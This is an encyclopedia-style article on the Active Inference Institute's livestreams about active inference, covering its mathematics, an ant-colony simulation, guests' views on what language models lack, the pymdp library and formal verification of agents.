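# Daniel Ari Friedman's Active Inference Institute livestreams on AI agents and language models

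## Friedman, the Institute and the first streams, 2020 to 2022

Daniel Ari Friedman is a biologist who studied ant colonies before he became co-founder and president of the Active Inference Institute, a US non-profit. The Institute broadcasts public discussions of active inference, the theory that an agent perceives, learns and acts by keeping its model of the world and its observations in agreement. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, is the theory's main author. The Institute has streamed paper discussions, guest talks and modelling tutorials since July 2020. Since 2023, many of these have dealt with language models (AI systems trained to predict text) and agents built from them. Friedman hosts streams and writes software and papers on AI. The early streams had little to do with chatbots, but they established the vocabulary that he and his guests later used to discuss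 them.

Friedman's *Resume* (2024) lists a genetics degree from the University of California, Davis, a Stanford doctorate under the biologist Deborah Gordon from 2014 to 2019, and a postdoctoral fellowship back at Davis that ran until 2023. His dissertation compared the behaviour, physiology and gene expression of red harvester ant colonies, for which he counted foragers in Arizona and dissected ant brains. In *From Ants to Active Inference with Daniel Ari Friedman* (2024), he told the interviewer Andrea Hiott that he had been puzzled that researchers had simulated ant colonies for decades, yet each group seemed to start from a fresh design. He rarely saw anyone show that two simulations were special cases of a more general model, though he said he did not know how well the record supported this impression. Active inference appealed to him as a common form for writing such models.

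The Institute grew out of a paper on active inference in remote teams, which Friedman and four colleagues were writing in 2020 under the name "Team Comm". According to the Active Inference Institute (2024), the group streamed its first discussion, of the paper "Narrative as active inference", on 28 July 2020 and published its own paper that September. In a July 2023 interview on the podcast No Way Out, *Active Inference = Real OODA*, Friedman said the group then saw a large and growing gap between what the theory promised and what anyone had done with it. He calls this gap "research debt", and said the group founded the Active Inference Lab to narrow it by teaching. The Lab later became the Institute.

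### The streams

Each LiveStream covers one paper over several sessions. Session .0 is a background video in which the host explains the paper. In *ActInf Livestream #036 ~ "Modelling ourselves"* (2022), for instance, Friedman and Bleu Knight introduced the ideas of a philosophy paper by Matt Sims and Giovanni Pezzulo. Sessions .1 and .2 are group discussions, where the host chairs and keeps participants on the text.

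In a GuestStream, the host introduces a visiting speaker and asks questions. The description of *ActInf GuestStream 073.1 ~ Lachlan Kent* lists Kent as speaking on two papers about the embodied self, with Anna Ciaunica joining for discussion. ModelStreams are for building things, usually with code. In one, listed on the Institute's page for *ActInf GuestStream 080.1 ~ Laura Desirée Di Paolo*, Bart van Erp and Albert Podusenko set out to build a drone with the software package RxInfer. Both series have lasted, with GuestStreams at number 126 and ModelStreams at number 20 in the Institute's *January 2026 Newsletter* (2026).

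Friedman told Hiott that the variety comes from letting people in. Someone with an idea from organisational psychology that shares a few keywords with active inference, but none of its mathematics, can still have a stream. "It's not a test that brings that in," he said. An invitation therefore doesn't show that a guest's claims are sound.

### The theory

An agent cannot observe most of what matters to it. Friedman's example on No Way Out is a room with a thermometer: the reading is observable, the true temperature is not. A generative model is the agent's probabilistic model of how such hidden states produce what it observes. With s for the hidden state and o for the observation, it has two parts:

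p(o, s) = p(o | s) p(s)

The first factor gives the chance of each observation in each state, and the second gives the agent's prior belief about the states.

Suppose the agent expects 40 degrees and reads 45. The mismatch is five degrees. The surprise is a different quantity, −ln p(o), which depends on how improbable the model made that reading and comes in units of information called nats. To calculate it exactly the agent must add up p(o, s) over every state the model allows, and in a large model that is often hopeless. So the agent holds an approximate belief q(s) and works with a quantity that it can compute, the variational free energy:

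F = Σ q(s) ln( q(s) / p(o, s) ) = KL( q(s) ‖ p(s | o) ) − ln p(o)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is never negative. F is therefore never lower than the surprise, and equals it only when q(s) is the exact Bayesian posterior. Lowering F improves the agent's beliefs. Friedman adds that variational methods had already been used in statistics and machine learning for decades.

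Beliefs about the present do not settle what to do next, because the consequences of an action lie in the future. Friston made this point at the Lab's first symposium, in June 2021, whose edited transcript Friston, Douglass and colleagues (2022) published as *Prof. Karl Friston, Applied Active Inference Symposium, June 21, 2021*. A statistician can minimise variational free energy all day; "That's only half the game," he said. The other half is expected free energy, the score that the agent gives to a possible course of action, or policy, π:

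G(π) = − Σ q(o | π) KL( q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π) ) − Σ q(o | π) ln p(o | C)

The first sum is the expected information gain, which is how far the agent expects its beliefs to move when it sees the result. The second measures how well the expected results fit the agent's preferences, C. Both carry a minus sign, so a policy that is expected to bring information or preferred outcomes gets a lower score, and lower is better. Friedman describes the first sum as "how much will I learn by taking this path?" He notes that the agent pursues what it prefers when there is nothing left to learn, and goes wherever it will learn most when it has no preferences.

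Suppose a prize lies behind the left door or the right, and an agent gives the two equal odds. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. It can consult a hint that is right 90% of the time. Whichever door the hint indicates, Bayes' rule moves the agent to odds of 90 to 10, and the entropy of that belief is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats. The expected information gain is therefore 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. A hint that is right half the time leaves the odds unchanged, so its gain is zero. All else being equal, the agent consults the first hint. But if that hint also brought results that scored more than 0.368 nats worse on the agent's preferences, the agent would choose the second.

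Once the hint has arrived, the relevant quantity becomes variational free energy, F. Suppose the hint favours the left door. If the agent keeps its beliefs at even odds, F is 1.204. If it moves to 90 to 10 in favour of the left door, F falls to its lowest possible value, 0.693, which is the surprise of the hint itself (−ln 0.5).

The last piece is the Markov blanket, the set of variables that statistically separates a system's internal states from its surroundings. Once the state of the blanket is known, the inside and the outside carry no further information about each other. Friedman illustrates this with time. The past affects the future only through the present, so the present is a blanket between them. An agent's blanket has an inbound side, which the theory identifies with perception, and an outbound side, which it identifies with action. Friedman told Hiott that one can draw a blanket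 around any element of a model, and that which side to label "internal" is a secondary choice. This is somewhat at odds with Friston's view at the symposium. Friston conceded that he may have oversimplified when he first borrowed the idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, since Pearl's account leaves out time. But he insisted that there is only one correct way to divide up a system, and that it has to be derived from the equations for how the system moves.

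Friedman's claims for the theory as a whole are more modest than its reputation. He compares it to a pen, which doesn't determine what word you will write, and to linear regression, which nobody expects to contain facts about a disease. He said on No Way Out that one could use it to describe a failing business or a car driving off a cliff. It is a way of making maps, which can be useless. Friston similarly holds that the underlying free energy principle is neither right nor wrong, and that a researcher has a testable hypothesis only after committing to a particular generative model of a particular system.

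Critics complain that a theory this general explains nothing. When Hiott raised this objection with Friedman, he had already responded to it on the earlier podcast, where he called the generality an opportunity to do the work of applying the theory. That is a fair answer, but it means that when an active inference model succeeds, much of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the generative model, and it can be hard to tell how much belongs to the theory.

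### The ant colony model

Friedman's own early attempt to apply active inference, *Active Inferants* (Friedman, Tschantz and colleagues, 2021), came out three days after the symposium. The paper, which Friston co-authored, simulates a foraging ant colony. It presents the simulation as the first active inference model of stigmergy, the coordination of animals through traces they leave in their surroundings. The Institute devoted LiveStream 029 to the paper.

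The simulated ants live on a grid of 40 by 40 squares, within which they can walk only in a T-shaped maze. The nest is at the foot of the T and the food at the end of one arm. Every 500 steps the food switches arms, and a run lasts 2,000 steps. An ant can sense one thing, the strength of a scent trail on a scale from 1 to 10, and only on its own square and the eight around it. At each step it

- senses the local scent,
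- revises its beliefs by lowering variational free energy,
- scores its nine possible moves (staying put is one) by expected free energy,
- draws a move at random, with better scores more likely, and takes it.

An ant lays scent only after finding food, continuing all the way home, and the scent slowly decays.

The ants prefer dense scent rather than food, and finding food only switches an ant from heading out to heading home. This reverses the usual description of foraging, in which food is the reward and the trail is the cue. Even so, colonies of 10, 30, 50 and 70 ants all found the food and recruited nestmates to it. In the example runs, the scent became concentrated on one arm, then gradually shifted to the other after the food moved. This shift did not appear when the ants had flat preferences, meaning that no level of scent was better than another.

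The evidence is thin in places, and the paper acknowledges most of these weaknesses. It shows representative runs, without a systematic search through the settings, and declines to generalise from the effect of colony size. The ants have no memory and do not learn, and the paper leaves curiosity, one of the theory's selling points, to future models. A built-in bias also steers every ant carrying food towards the nest. The paper does not compare these ants with ones that climb the scent gradient by a simple rule that doesn't involve free energy. The simulation therefore shows that local inference is enough to run this colony in this maze, but not whether it is needed.

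Still, the model helps explain why Friedman thinks a group can have intelligence. No ant has a map or could report which arm leads to the food. The trail on the ground holds that information, and each ant reads only the few squares within reach. Friedman and colleagues call this an extended generative model, meaning that some of the model's parameters are in the environment instead of in the agent. Their human comparison is the traffic signal, which reduces drivers' need to predict what others will do.

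Friedman made the same point to Hiott. When she spoke of measuring individual ants, he answered, "Isn't that the question?" A reading from one ant may be a measurement of the colony, much as a reading of blood flow describes a vessel rather than any particular cell. He also applied the idea to people and computers. Data on a hard drive, like pheromone on the ground, is dead information until an agent responds to it.

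The ant model partly supports this. The paper states that the decision process it simulates belongs to a single forager, not the colony, and that it uses the mathematics as a tool, without claiming that real ants calculate free energies. A group can evidently solve a problem that none of its members represents, but the simulation does not test whether the group itself has beliefs and preferences. Later work has at least shown that the approach works beyond ants. In *Collective behavior from surprise minimization*, a study of animals moving in groups, agents with a simple model of their neighbours reproduced the social forces at the core of classical models of collective motion.

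### The 2021 symposium

Friedman hosted the symposium of 21 June 2021, where he and other Lab members put prepared questions to Friston in three sessions, on education, communication and tools. Friedman summed up each of Friston's long answers in a few sentences before moving on. He reported about 75 livestreams in the first eleven months and said the purpose of the Lab's communications was "to make Active Inference accessible, well known, and well understood".

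In the third session, Friedman quoted Friston's 2019 remark that technology extends active inference beyond the single person, and took it to mean that our devices are part of how we think. He then announced that the Lab was assembling a team to enter an active inference agent in a challenge built on NetHack, a video game drawn in text characters. He hoped a good showing would change the minds of people who assumed that such an agent had to be a network of three billion parameters trained for six months, and asked, "What if it's enough to just be curious and to want to succeed?"

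At that point the Lab had a plan but no results. Friston went further, saying that winning over machine-learning researchers would require beating ordinary deep learning by an order of magnitude, and that this would be easy because most of their benchmarks are really inference problems. He cited no benchmark on which anyone had done it. The AI systems that later streams discuss took the opposite approach, using networks far larger than the one Friedman hoped to do without.

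Friston also described a series of increasingly sophisticated machines. The simplest is a thermostat, which reacts but cannot plan. A warehouse robot can plan, because its generative model includes the consequences of its own actions. The next machine controls its own attention, which Friston compared to the attention mechanism in transformers, the networks behind today's language models, though he admitted that he did not know the technology. After that comes a machine that infers its own state of mind from evidence such as a low battery, and then one with a minimal sense of self. Friston argued that a self is worth the extra complexity only for an agent that lives among others like it and has to work out which of them did what. Friedman replied that a phone's owner currently worries about its battery, and that the phone might as well do the worrying instead.

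To build such things, Friston said, anyone could use off-the-shelf software for inference and learning, which he considered solved problems. "The real problem is writing down the generative model," he said, by which he meant deciding which hidden factors it should contain and how they interact. Human experts could propose candidate structures, or a programmer could start with too large a model and prune it, but he did not think anyone had a clear answer.

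## Guests on what language models lack, from 2023

In 2021 Friston thought that the hard part of building an agent was writing down its generative model. Language models avoid this step by learning a model of text from examples, without anyone first deciding which hidden factors it should contain. From late 2023 several of the Institute's guests argued that such models still lacked something important, with suggestions ranging from an explicit model of the world to a metabolism.

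### A separate world model

Phoebe Klett of Normal Computing gave GuestStream 065.1, "Towards Bayesian World Models". In the abstract the Active Inference Institute posted with the talk, Klett holds that "System-2 thinking", or slow and deliberate reasoning, will necessarily require more than an autoregressive language model, which generates text by predicting each piece from those before it. Klett quotes Yoshua Bengio and Edward Hu's complaint that in current models "the world model and the inference machine are one and the same". The same weights hold what the network has learned about the world and how it reasons from that knowledge, so an engineer cannot correct one without risking damage to the other.

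Klett proposes, among other things, to use language models as "likelihood machines" alongside a separate world model. Bayes' rule shows how this division of labour could work. With h for a hypothesis and t for a piece of text,

p(h | t) ∝ p(t | h) p(h)

The world model supplies p(h), the probability of the hypothesis before the text arrives. The language model supplies p(t | h), the probability of that text if the hypothesis were true. Suppose a factory's world model gives a pump fault a probability of 0.2 and a sensor fault 0.8. A technician's note describes a slow fall in pressure, and the language model makes that note six times as probable given a pump fault as given a sensor fault. The two weights are 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the pump is now the more likely cause, at 60%. If the factory fits better pumps, someone can lower the 0.2 without changing the language model.

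The scheme is only as reliable as its likelihoods. The probability a language model assigns to a note depends on the note's length and phrasing as well as what it reports, so the factor of six might reflect how the technician wrote the note more than the condition of the pump.

The word "necessarily" has turned out to be too strong. Current models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer are still autoregressive, and they reason deliberately by any ordinary standard. Klett's demand for explainability in high-stakes uses is easier to defend, since nobody can look up such a model's prior and change it. That demand would no longer be compelling if someone could read calibrated beliefs directly from a language model and edit them reliably.

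### The missing loop

Outside the streams, Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on the alignment of complex systems at Charles University, offered a different diagnosis. It first appeared in an April forum post by Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023), *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*. That November, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argued in *Predictive Minds* that language models already fit active inference in most respects. In training, a model lowers its prediction error on incoming text, which they liken to perception. Once released, it also acts, because people publish its text, carry out its plans and connect it to other software. The main thing it lacks is a way to perceive the results of its actions. Developers trained a new model only once a year or so, and little of what the old one had caused appeared in the training data.

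Kulveit and colleagues use their framework to explain hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact. They ask the reader to imagine a life spent overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes between years, places and speakers. Someone draws her sword and denounces heretics, and the listener cannot tell whether this is history, a fantasy tale or a video game. On this account, a system that learns from text with no fixed vantage point should treat invented worlds much like the real one. They suggest presenting training documents in a more orderly way and separating the model's own output from the user's. If developers did both and hallucination stayed just as common, that would count against the explanation.

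Alec Tschantz, a co-author of Friedman's ant paper, replied to the forum post that the loop is in a sense already closed. A language model observes its context window, the stretch of text it works from, and writes into the same window. Whatever else writes there, such as a human user, is its environment. Tschantz granted that this is odd, because an animal acts on the world and then observes the effect, whereas a language model writes directly into what it observes. But a model that asks a question is closer to the animal's case, because it gets the user to supply the next observation. He also suggested that the model's probabilities over text could serve as its preferences. If an outside process keeps inserting improbable words, the model steers back towards more probable text, much as a body brings its temperature back to 37 degrees.

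Tschantz was describing a loop within a conversation, but Kulveit and colleagues also require that what a model does after release feeds into the training of a similar successor. They say that learning from the context or searching the web gives only a "minimal version" of the loop. The earlier April post, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, had treated internet access as one way to close it.

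Tool-using agents have since gained a loop between action and observation within a task. A coding agent edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again, so what it reads depends on what it has just done. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) describes a second loop that people now build around this one. They put work in a queue, a machine attempts it and stops, and surrounding software checks whether the job is finished. If not, the software continues the session, starts a new one with altered context or sends the task to another machine.

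Active inference separates inferring the present state of things from the slower learning of a model's parameters, and Friedman's simulated ants did only the first. If those ants count as active inference agents, frozen weights don't disqualify a coding agent. The claim that deployed systems lack a loop is therefore out of date. Having a loop doesn't make them active inference agents, since a thermostat has one too. It remains open whether a coding agent chooses actions by anything like expected free energy, for instance by running a test because the result would settle an uncertainty.

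The forecasts in *Predictive Minds* concern the slower loop, through training. Kulveit and colleagues expect models to become more self-aware as this loop tightens. They compare the model to a person trying to find themselves on dozens of security-camera feeds. The person can look for their own hair colour, but waving a hand is much more effective.

They also expect models to make the world more like their own predictions. In the forum post's example, a model finds a good way to explain a formula, people repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, and the next training run reinforces whatever computation produced it. This doesn't require anyone to give the model a goal. One could test it by checking whether phrases peculiar to one model become more common on the web and then in its successor's output, beyond what shared human sources would explain. Agents whose feedback loop runs through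 the context window provide little evidence for or against this effect.

### Bodies and hardware

In GuestStream 080.1, Laura Desirée Di Paolo proposed a use for systems that lack a body. In *Active inference goes to school*, she, Ben White, Avel Guénin-Carlut, Axel Constant and Andy Clark start from the premise that bodily interaction with material things is essential to human learning. They consider generative AI "alien" by comparison. They treat learners as people who forage for information and correct prediction errors, and they look to Montessori classrooms, where adults carefully prepare the surroundings for this. In a Montessori cylinder block, for example, each cylinder fits properly in only one hole, so a child who misplaces one ends up with a cylinder that won't fit and can find the mistake without a teacher. Di Paolo and her colleagues want generative AI to help produce a similar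 sequence of precise errors that learners correct for themselves.

A chatbot that gives learners the answer keeps them from encountering their own mistakes, so a lot depends on how a teacher sets it up. A school could test this by giving one group an assistant that provides answers and another group an assistant that lets mistakes surface, then comparing how both groups do later without help. If the second group did no better, that would count against the proposal, regardless of the merits of active inference.

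The computer scientist Alexander Ororbia thinks the kind of intelligence he wants to build requires physical structure. LiveStream 056 discussed his neural networks based on predictive coding and *Mortal Computation*, a review he wrote with Friston. A computation is mortal when its program can't be separated from the hardware that runs it, so the program ends when the hardware does. Language models are the opposite, because anyone with the weights can run the same model in another data centre. In Thoughtforms Life's *Discussion on mortal computations with Alexander Ororbia, Karl Friston and Chris Fields*, Ororbia said that people draw neural networks as dots and arrows for teaching, but that this shape doesn't matter to the network itself, which is "just a pile of linear algebra".

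Ororbia and Friston describe mortality in terms of the Markov blanket and the circular way inference, learning and selection affect one another. They hope this will guide work on brain-like chips and hybrid agents, including "sentient organoids" grown from living cells. Their premise that intelligence must depend on a particular body is doubtful. Software that anyone can copy can already solve many kinds of problems, and each new ability it gains counts against the premise, at least for problem-solving. A similar claim about sentience would be much harder to refute, because there is no agreed test for sentience in either kind of machine.

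### Consciousness

The philosopher Wanja Wiese gave a talk for the Active Inference Institute titled "Could large language models be conscious? A perspective from the free energy principle". In May 2024 he discussed selfhood and AI awareness on Active Inference Insights, an Institute podcast hosted by Darius Parvizi-Wayne. The framework cannot settle Wiese's question alone. Friedman himself says it is general enough to describe a failing business, so fitting its description is not evidence that a language model has experiences. An answer also depends on a premise about what consciousness requires, and most of the dispute is about that premise.

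Ryota Kanai drew on higher-order theories, which hold that a perception is conscious when the system also represents that perception. Read loosely, this condition is met by almost any neural network, because its later layers represent earlier ones. In the abstract on the Active Inference Institute's page for GuestStream 079.1, Kanai, Ryota Takatsuki and Ippei Fujisawa set a stricter condition, that the higher-order representation must capture the process that produced the first-order one. They built "meta-networks", which take whole neural networks as input, compress each to a point in an abstract space and reconstruct it from that point. The meta-networks placed image networks and sound networks in separate parts of the space, so the compressed code had captured something about how each kind works.

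That result is about telling networks apart, which is far from having experiences. Kanai and colleagues leave open whether brains do anything similar, but their proposal predicts brain regions that represent the processing between other regions. It would fail as an account of human consciousness if no such regions were found, or if people who had lost them still had ordinary experiences. The abstract does not discuss language models. Researchers applying the proposal to one would look for representations of the model's own processing and give little weight to fluent talk about feelings.

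For Borjan Milinković and Jaan Aru, the requirement concerns the physical machine. The Active Inference Institute's *March 2026 Newsletter* (2026) lists their GuestStream, 127.1, as a highlight of the month. In *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), a summary of their paper for Research in Estonia, they give three properties of computation in brains. It is hybrid, meaning that discrete events such as spikes interact with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry. Its scales are inseparable, so changing the physical implementation changes the computation. It is also metabolically grounded, meaning that limits on energy shape what the brain can represent and how it learns.

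In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, a talk on the biologist Michael Levin's channel, Milinković explained that a digital computer's instruction set insulates a program from the circuits underneath, so the same code runs on different hardware. His evidence that brains differ includes neurons that never spike. They pass on a graded voltage, which can carry more information per second than a train of spikes and uses less energy. They also merge the separate signals of many spiking neurons into a continuous one.

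Milinković and Aru argue that if consciousness depends on this kind of computation, scaling up digital AI may not produce it, though a new sort of machine might. They do not hold that only living tissue can be conscious, and they accept that digital systems can become more capable in the meantime.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) questions the "if". Milinković and Aru appeal to the unity and temporal coherence of experience, but they have not established that the three properties are part of what consciousness is. The properties might be accidents of how animals became conscious. The non-spiking neurons, for example, show that brains are efficient but leave open whether efficiency has anything to do with experience. A neuroscientist could refute the claim about brains by finding one level of description that predicts everything of interest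 without reference to the levels below. Refuting the link to consciousness would require a conscious machine with cleanly separated levels and some way of recognising that it is conscious.

Hongju Pae, a research fellow at the Institute, ties subjectivity to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Pae argues in CEAR Lab's research plan, *Perspective Architectures for Coherent & Attuned Artificial Agency*, that current methods shape behaviour from outside, mostly through reward functions, and ignore how an agent forms and keeps a coherent outlook. The Active Inference Institute's *February 2026 Newsletter* (2026) is more cautious, stating that this "may be foundational for robust AI alignment". The Institute also raised $20,255 for the project through a crowdfunding campaign.

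The first experiment is small. Pae (2026), in *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents*, built an agent with a fast internal state for what it currently senses and a slow one, g, which is meant to serve as its perspective. At each step g moves only a fraction d of the way towards a new value h:

g(t) = (1 − d) g(t − 1) + d h(t)

The agent moves about a grid of three zones that differ only in how noisy its observations are. It gets no reward and learns from its prediction errors. By the end of 48,000 training steps, it was spending almost all its time in the quietest zone. Pae then repeatedly swapped the noise levels of the quietest and noisiest zones, every 40 steps in the main test. After each swap, g drifted gradually along a path that depended on the direction of the change, while the randomness of the agent's choices fluctuated quickly and depended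 little on direction. Pae calls g's dependence on history a measurable signature of "perspective-like subjectivity", but concedes that it falls short of full subjectivity.

A sceptic might expect much of that from the design alone, since the equation and a training penalty on rapid change both make g slow. A running average of recent noise would also rise after one kind of swap and fall after the other, and Pae compares g with the agent's choices but not with such an average. Pae also did not alter g directly to see whether behaviour followed, though the paper lists this as future work. Two later designs go further. In *Same World, Differently Given* (2026), the slow state feeds back into perception, and *Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents* (2026) adds signals about the state of a simulated body.

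The step from perspective to alignment is the weakest part of Pae's argument. An agent with a stable outlook can still have bad aims, and the stability then makes it harder to correct. Under Pae's plan, agents with coherent perspectives would become legible to one another, and a minimal form of alignment would emerge without shared objectives. But chess opponents can read each other very well and still want opposite results. The plan includes comparing agents with and without the perspective variable under matched conditions. If researchers extended this comparison to tasks where human intentions are at stake, and both kinds of agent respected those intentions equally well, Pae's claim would lose most of its support.

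### The evidence for active inference

Several of these arguments use active inference as a standard, so it matters how well the theory describes the minds it was meant to explain. Rowan Hodson, Marishka Mehta and Ryan Smith reviewed the evidence in the paper behind GuestStream 071.1. They distinguish active inference, as a theory of decisions, from predictive coding, a theory of perception in which the brain predicts its input and passes on the errors. In the abstract posted by the Active Inference Institute, they report "modest support" for predictive coding, but add that models that simply detect features and pass them forward can also explain some of the positive results.

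Most studies of active inference fit a model to people's behaviour to describe differences between individuals or groups. The models fit reasonably well, but researchers have not focused on testing the theory itself. That would require formal comparison with rivals such as model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeats rewarded actions without modelling why they were rewarded.

Without such a comparison, a good fit is only weak evidence for a model. Suppose a person makes 100 choices between two options, and an active inference model assigns a probability of 0.70 to each choice the person made, compared with 0.50 for guessing. If a rival model with the same number of adjustable parameters assigns 0.72 to each, the full set of choices is (0.72/0.70)^100, or about 17, times more probable under the rival.

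Kulveit had made a similar distinction in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. He thought neuroscientists were fairly comfortable with the idea that brains predict their sensory input, but more divided over whether the same equations guide action. Hodson and colleagues are more skeptical, even about sensory prediction.

Arguments that language models fall short because active inference demands a loop, a body or a certain way of choosing actions therefore start from a doubtful premise. The models may well lack these things, but researchers have yet to show that human intelligence depends on them. For the same reason, Kulveit and colleagues cannot rely on the theory alone to predict that tighter loops will make models self-aware. Klett's proposal depends less on the theory, because a separate world model could be good engineering even if no brain works that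 way. Milinković and Aru base their argument on neurophysiology, so the review hardly affects it.

Language-model agents are in one respect easier to test than people, because a researcher can record every action, rerun the same task hundreds of times and vary what each tool would reveal. The researcher can then check whether expected free energy predicts the agent's choices better than a simpler rule.

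## Streams on building agents and checking AI systems, from late 2023

*pymdp* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) introduced an open-source Python library of the same name for building active inference agents in worlds with a finite number of states. The programmer writes in the rule that an agent chooses its actions by expected free energy, so nobody has to guess whether it does. Conor Heins and five other guests presented version 1.0.0 of the library in ModelStream 007.3, according to the Active Inference Institute's *April 2026 Newsletter* (2026).

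### Building an agent in pymdp

The agent in pymdp's *T-Maze Demo* is a simulated rat at the centre of a T-shaped maze. One arm of the T holds cheese and the other gives an electric shock, and a cue at the foot of the T shows which is which. The programmer describes this world to the agent in four sets of arrays:

| Array | What it holds | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| A | The probability of each observation in each hidden state | For outcomes, a 3 × 5 × 2 array: nothing, cheese or shock, at five locations, with the cheese on the left or the right |
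| B | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | The rat can stay or move to an adjacent square, and the cheese stays put |
| C | Preferences over observations | Cheese +2, shock −3, everything else 0 |
| D | Beliefs at the start | The rat is at the centre, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side |

The agent then repeats a cycle that takes four lines of code in pymdp's older documentation. The function infer_states revises the agent's beliefs to fit the latest observation. Then infer_policies scores the candidate sequences of moves by expected free energy, and sample_action picks a move. The last function, step, carries out the move in the maze and returns the next observation. In version 1.0.0, a single function, rollout, runs the whole loop. According to pymdp's *Release Notes*, the library now reports expected free energy with its sign reversed,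 so higher scores are better.

The numbers in C determine whether the rat gambles on an arm. Suppose it compares one visit to an arm with one visit to the cue (the demo scores sequences of two moves). An arm gives cheese or a shock with equal odds, so its expected preference is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5. The visit would also reveal where the cheese is, which adds ln 2 = 0.693 nats and brings the arm's score to 0.193. The cue gives the same information with no risk of a shock and scores 0.693, so the rat reads the cue. If the programmer had set the shock at −1, the arm would score 0.5 + 0.693 = 1.193 and the rat would gamble.

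In the basic version, the programmer copies A and B from the maze, so the rat's model of how the maze works is always correct. Later versions add noise and let the agent learn A and B, sometimes from an incorrect starting structure.

Version 1.0.0 runs on graphics processors, simulates many agents at once and can search a tree of possible futures. In *Announcement*, Heins expects it to be especially useful in computational neuroscience, cognitive modelling and computational psychiatry, where researchers fit models of decision-making to people's behaviour. It is therefore mainly a research tool rather than a rival to commercial AI agents. Programmers can now also train a neural network to supply a pymdp agent with its observations. As in Klett's hybrid design, the network would handle messy input, while a separate model would do the rest in a form that people could inspect.

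### Drones and simulated robots

A drone's position and speed vary continuously, so they do not fit into a short list of states. For ModelStream 010.1, van Erp and Podusenko used RxInfer, which works by message passing. Each part of the model sends its neighbours a summary of what it implies about the variables they share, and the agent combines these messages to form its beliefs. The Active Inference Institute advertised the session as a live demonstration for novices and researchers, and its description contains no flight measurements.

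Melih Kandemir's ModelStream 021.1, from early 2026, draws on *Distributional Active Inference* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2026), a paper he co-wrote that includes measurements. He and his colleagues write that active inference has so far brought no major practical gains to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. In their view, earlier attempts mostly rederived familiar ways of encouraging exploration.

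Most of those earlier agents learn how the world changes and then plan by simulating it, which takes a lot of computation for a robot with many joints. Akgül and colleagues' agent skips the simulation and learns the whole distribution of future reward after each action, which includes the average result and how often the result is very bad or very good. A neural network first compresses what the robot senses into fewer variables, so the agent can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones.

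The compression helps when the task depends on less information than the agent observes. In one grid world, the agent saw two coordinates, but only one combination of them mattered for reaching the goal. As the goal moved further away, both comparison methods failed while the new agent kept reaching it. In a version with no such combination, the methods did about equally well.

Akgül and colleagues then ran 19 simulated control tasks and ranked the methods on final performance, with 1 as the best rank. Among four methods, their agent's average rank was 1.6 on soft robots and 1.5 on jointed ones. When the robots worked from camera images, it averaged 2.0 among five methods. The same algorithm with only the active inference component removed averaged 2.0, 2.6 and 3.8, respectively. The full version took about 12% more computing time than comparable methods. Ranks don't show the size of a lead,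 but the learning curves show clear leads on some of the hardest tasks and rough parity on others.

It is less clear how much of this supports active inference. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that the agent never calculates expected free energy and has no separate term for gaining information. It explores because its estimates of reward are uncertain. Akgül and colleagues also cite the review by Hodson and colleagues as substantial empirical support for the theory, which is more than the review claimed. The agent is also harder to inspect than pymdp's rat, because nobody can read its beliefs and preferences from a table.

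### Verifying an agent with PRISM

A programmer can calculate how an agent as simple as the rat will behave, not just inspect it. James McClure and Gethin Norman gave a ModelStream on "Formal Verification of Discrete Active Inference Systems in PRISM". The Active Inference Institute's *June 2026 Newsletter* (2026) lists it as 009.1, although the earlier drone stream was 010.1. Norman shared a 2016 award with Marta Kwiatkowska and David Parker for inventing and maintaining PRISM, according to his profile at the University of Glasgow's *School of Computing Science*.

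PRISM is a probabilistic model checker. The user gives it a mathematical model of a system and a property written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. PRISM then works out whether the property holds, or how probable it is. The newsletter lists McClure and Norman's title without their models or results, but the general method is well established, and the rat can illustrate it.

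Suppose the cue is right 90% of the time and the rat always follows it. A model checker can calculate that the rat gets a shock in exactly 10% of runs. Simulating the rat many times would give a fair estimate of that figure, but simulation often misses rare failures. If a failure happens once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 simulated runs have about a 90% chance of missing it. The model checker covers every branch the model allows, however improbable.

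*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) applies PRISM to another kind of agent with explicit beliefs and plans. A script translates the agent's program into a PRISM model with one variable for each belief and one for the state of each plan. The model alternates between updating the beliefs and updating the plans. A user can then compute, for example, the maximum probability that the agent will ever execute "go left" and "go right" at the same time.

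Active inference agents are harder to check because their beliefs are probabilities, which can take infinitely many values. An agent that starts from a fixed belief and runs for a few steps can reach only some of them, but longer tasks need approximation. In earlier work on systems with hidden states, Norman and Parker laid a grid over the possible beliefs. The general problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case, so they calculated lower and upper bounds on the answer.

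Such grids grow quickly with the number of hidden states. If each probability must be a multiple of 0.1, a belief about two states has 11 possible values. A belief about ten states has 92,378, and one about twenty has more than 20 million.

Even an exact answer from PRISM applies only to the model it was given. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) distinguishes an agent's generative model from the generative process, which is the environment that produces its observations. The agent's arrays only approximate that environment. If the real cue is right 70% of the time, the rat faces a 30% risk of a shock, regardless of what PRISM calculated from a model that assumed 90%.

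### Grading AI without an answer key

Language models don't have the small table of beliefs that PRISM takes as input, so developers mostly judge their output, often using another model as the judge. In GuestStream 067.1, Andrés Corrada discussed how to check judges when nobody has the correct answers. According to the abstract posted by the Active Inference Institute, he counts only how often the judges agree or disagree, regardless of what the questions are about. Algebra connects those counts to the scores the judges could have earned, so a program can reject any logically impossible set of scores. He reports an exact solution for a single test in which each question has two possible answers.

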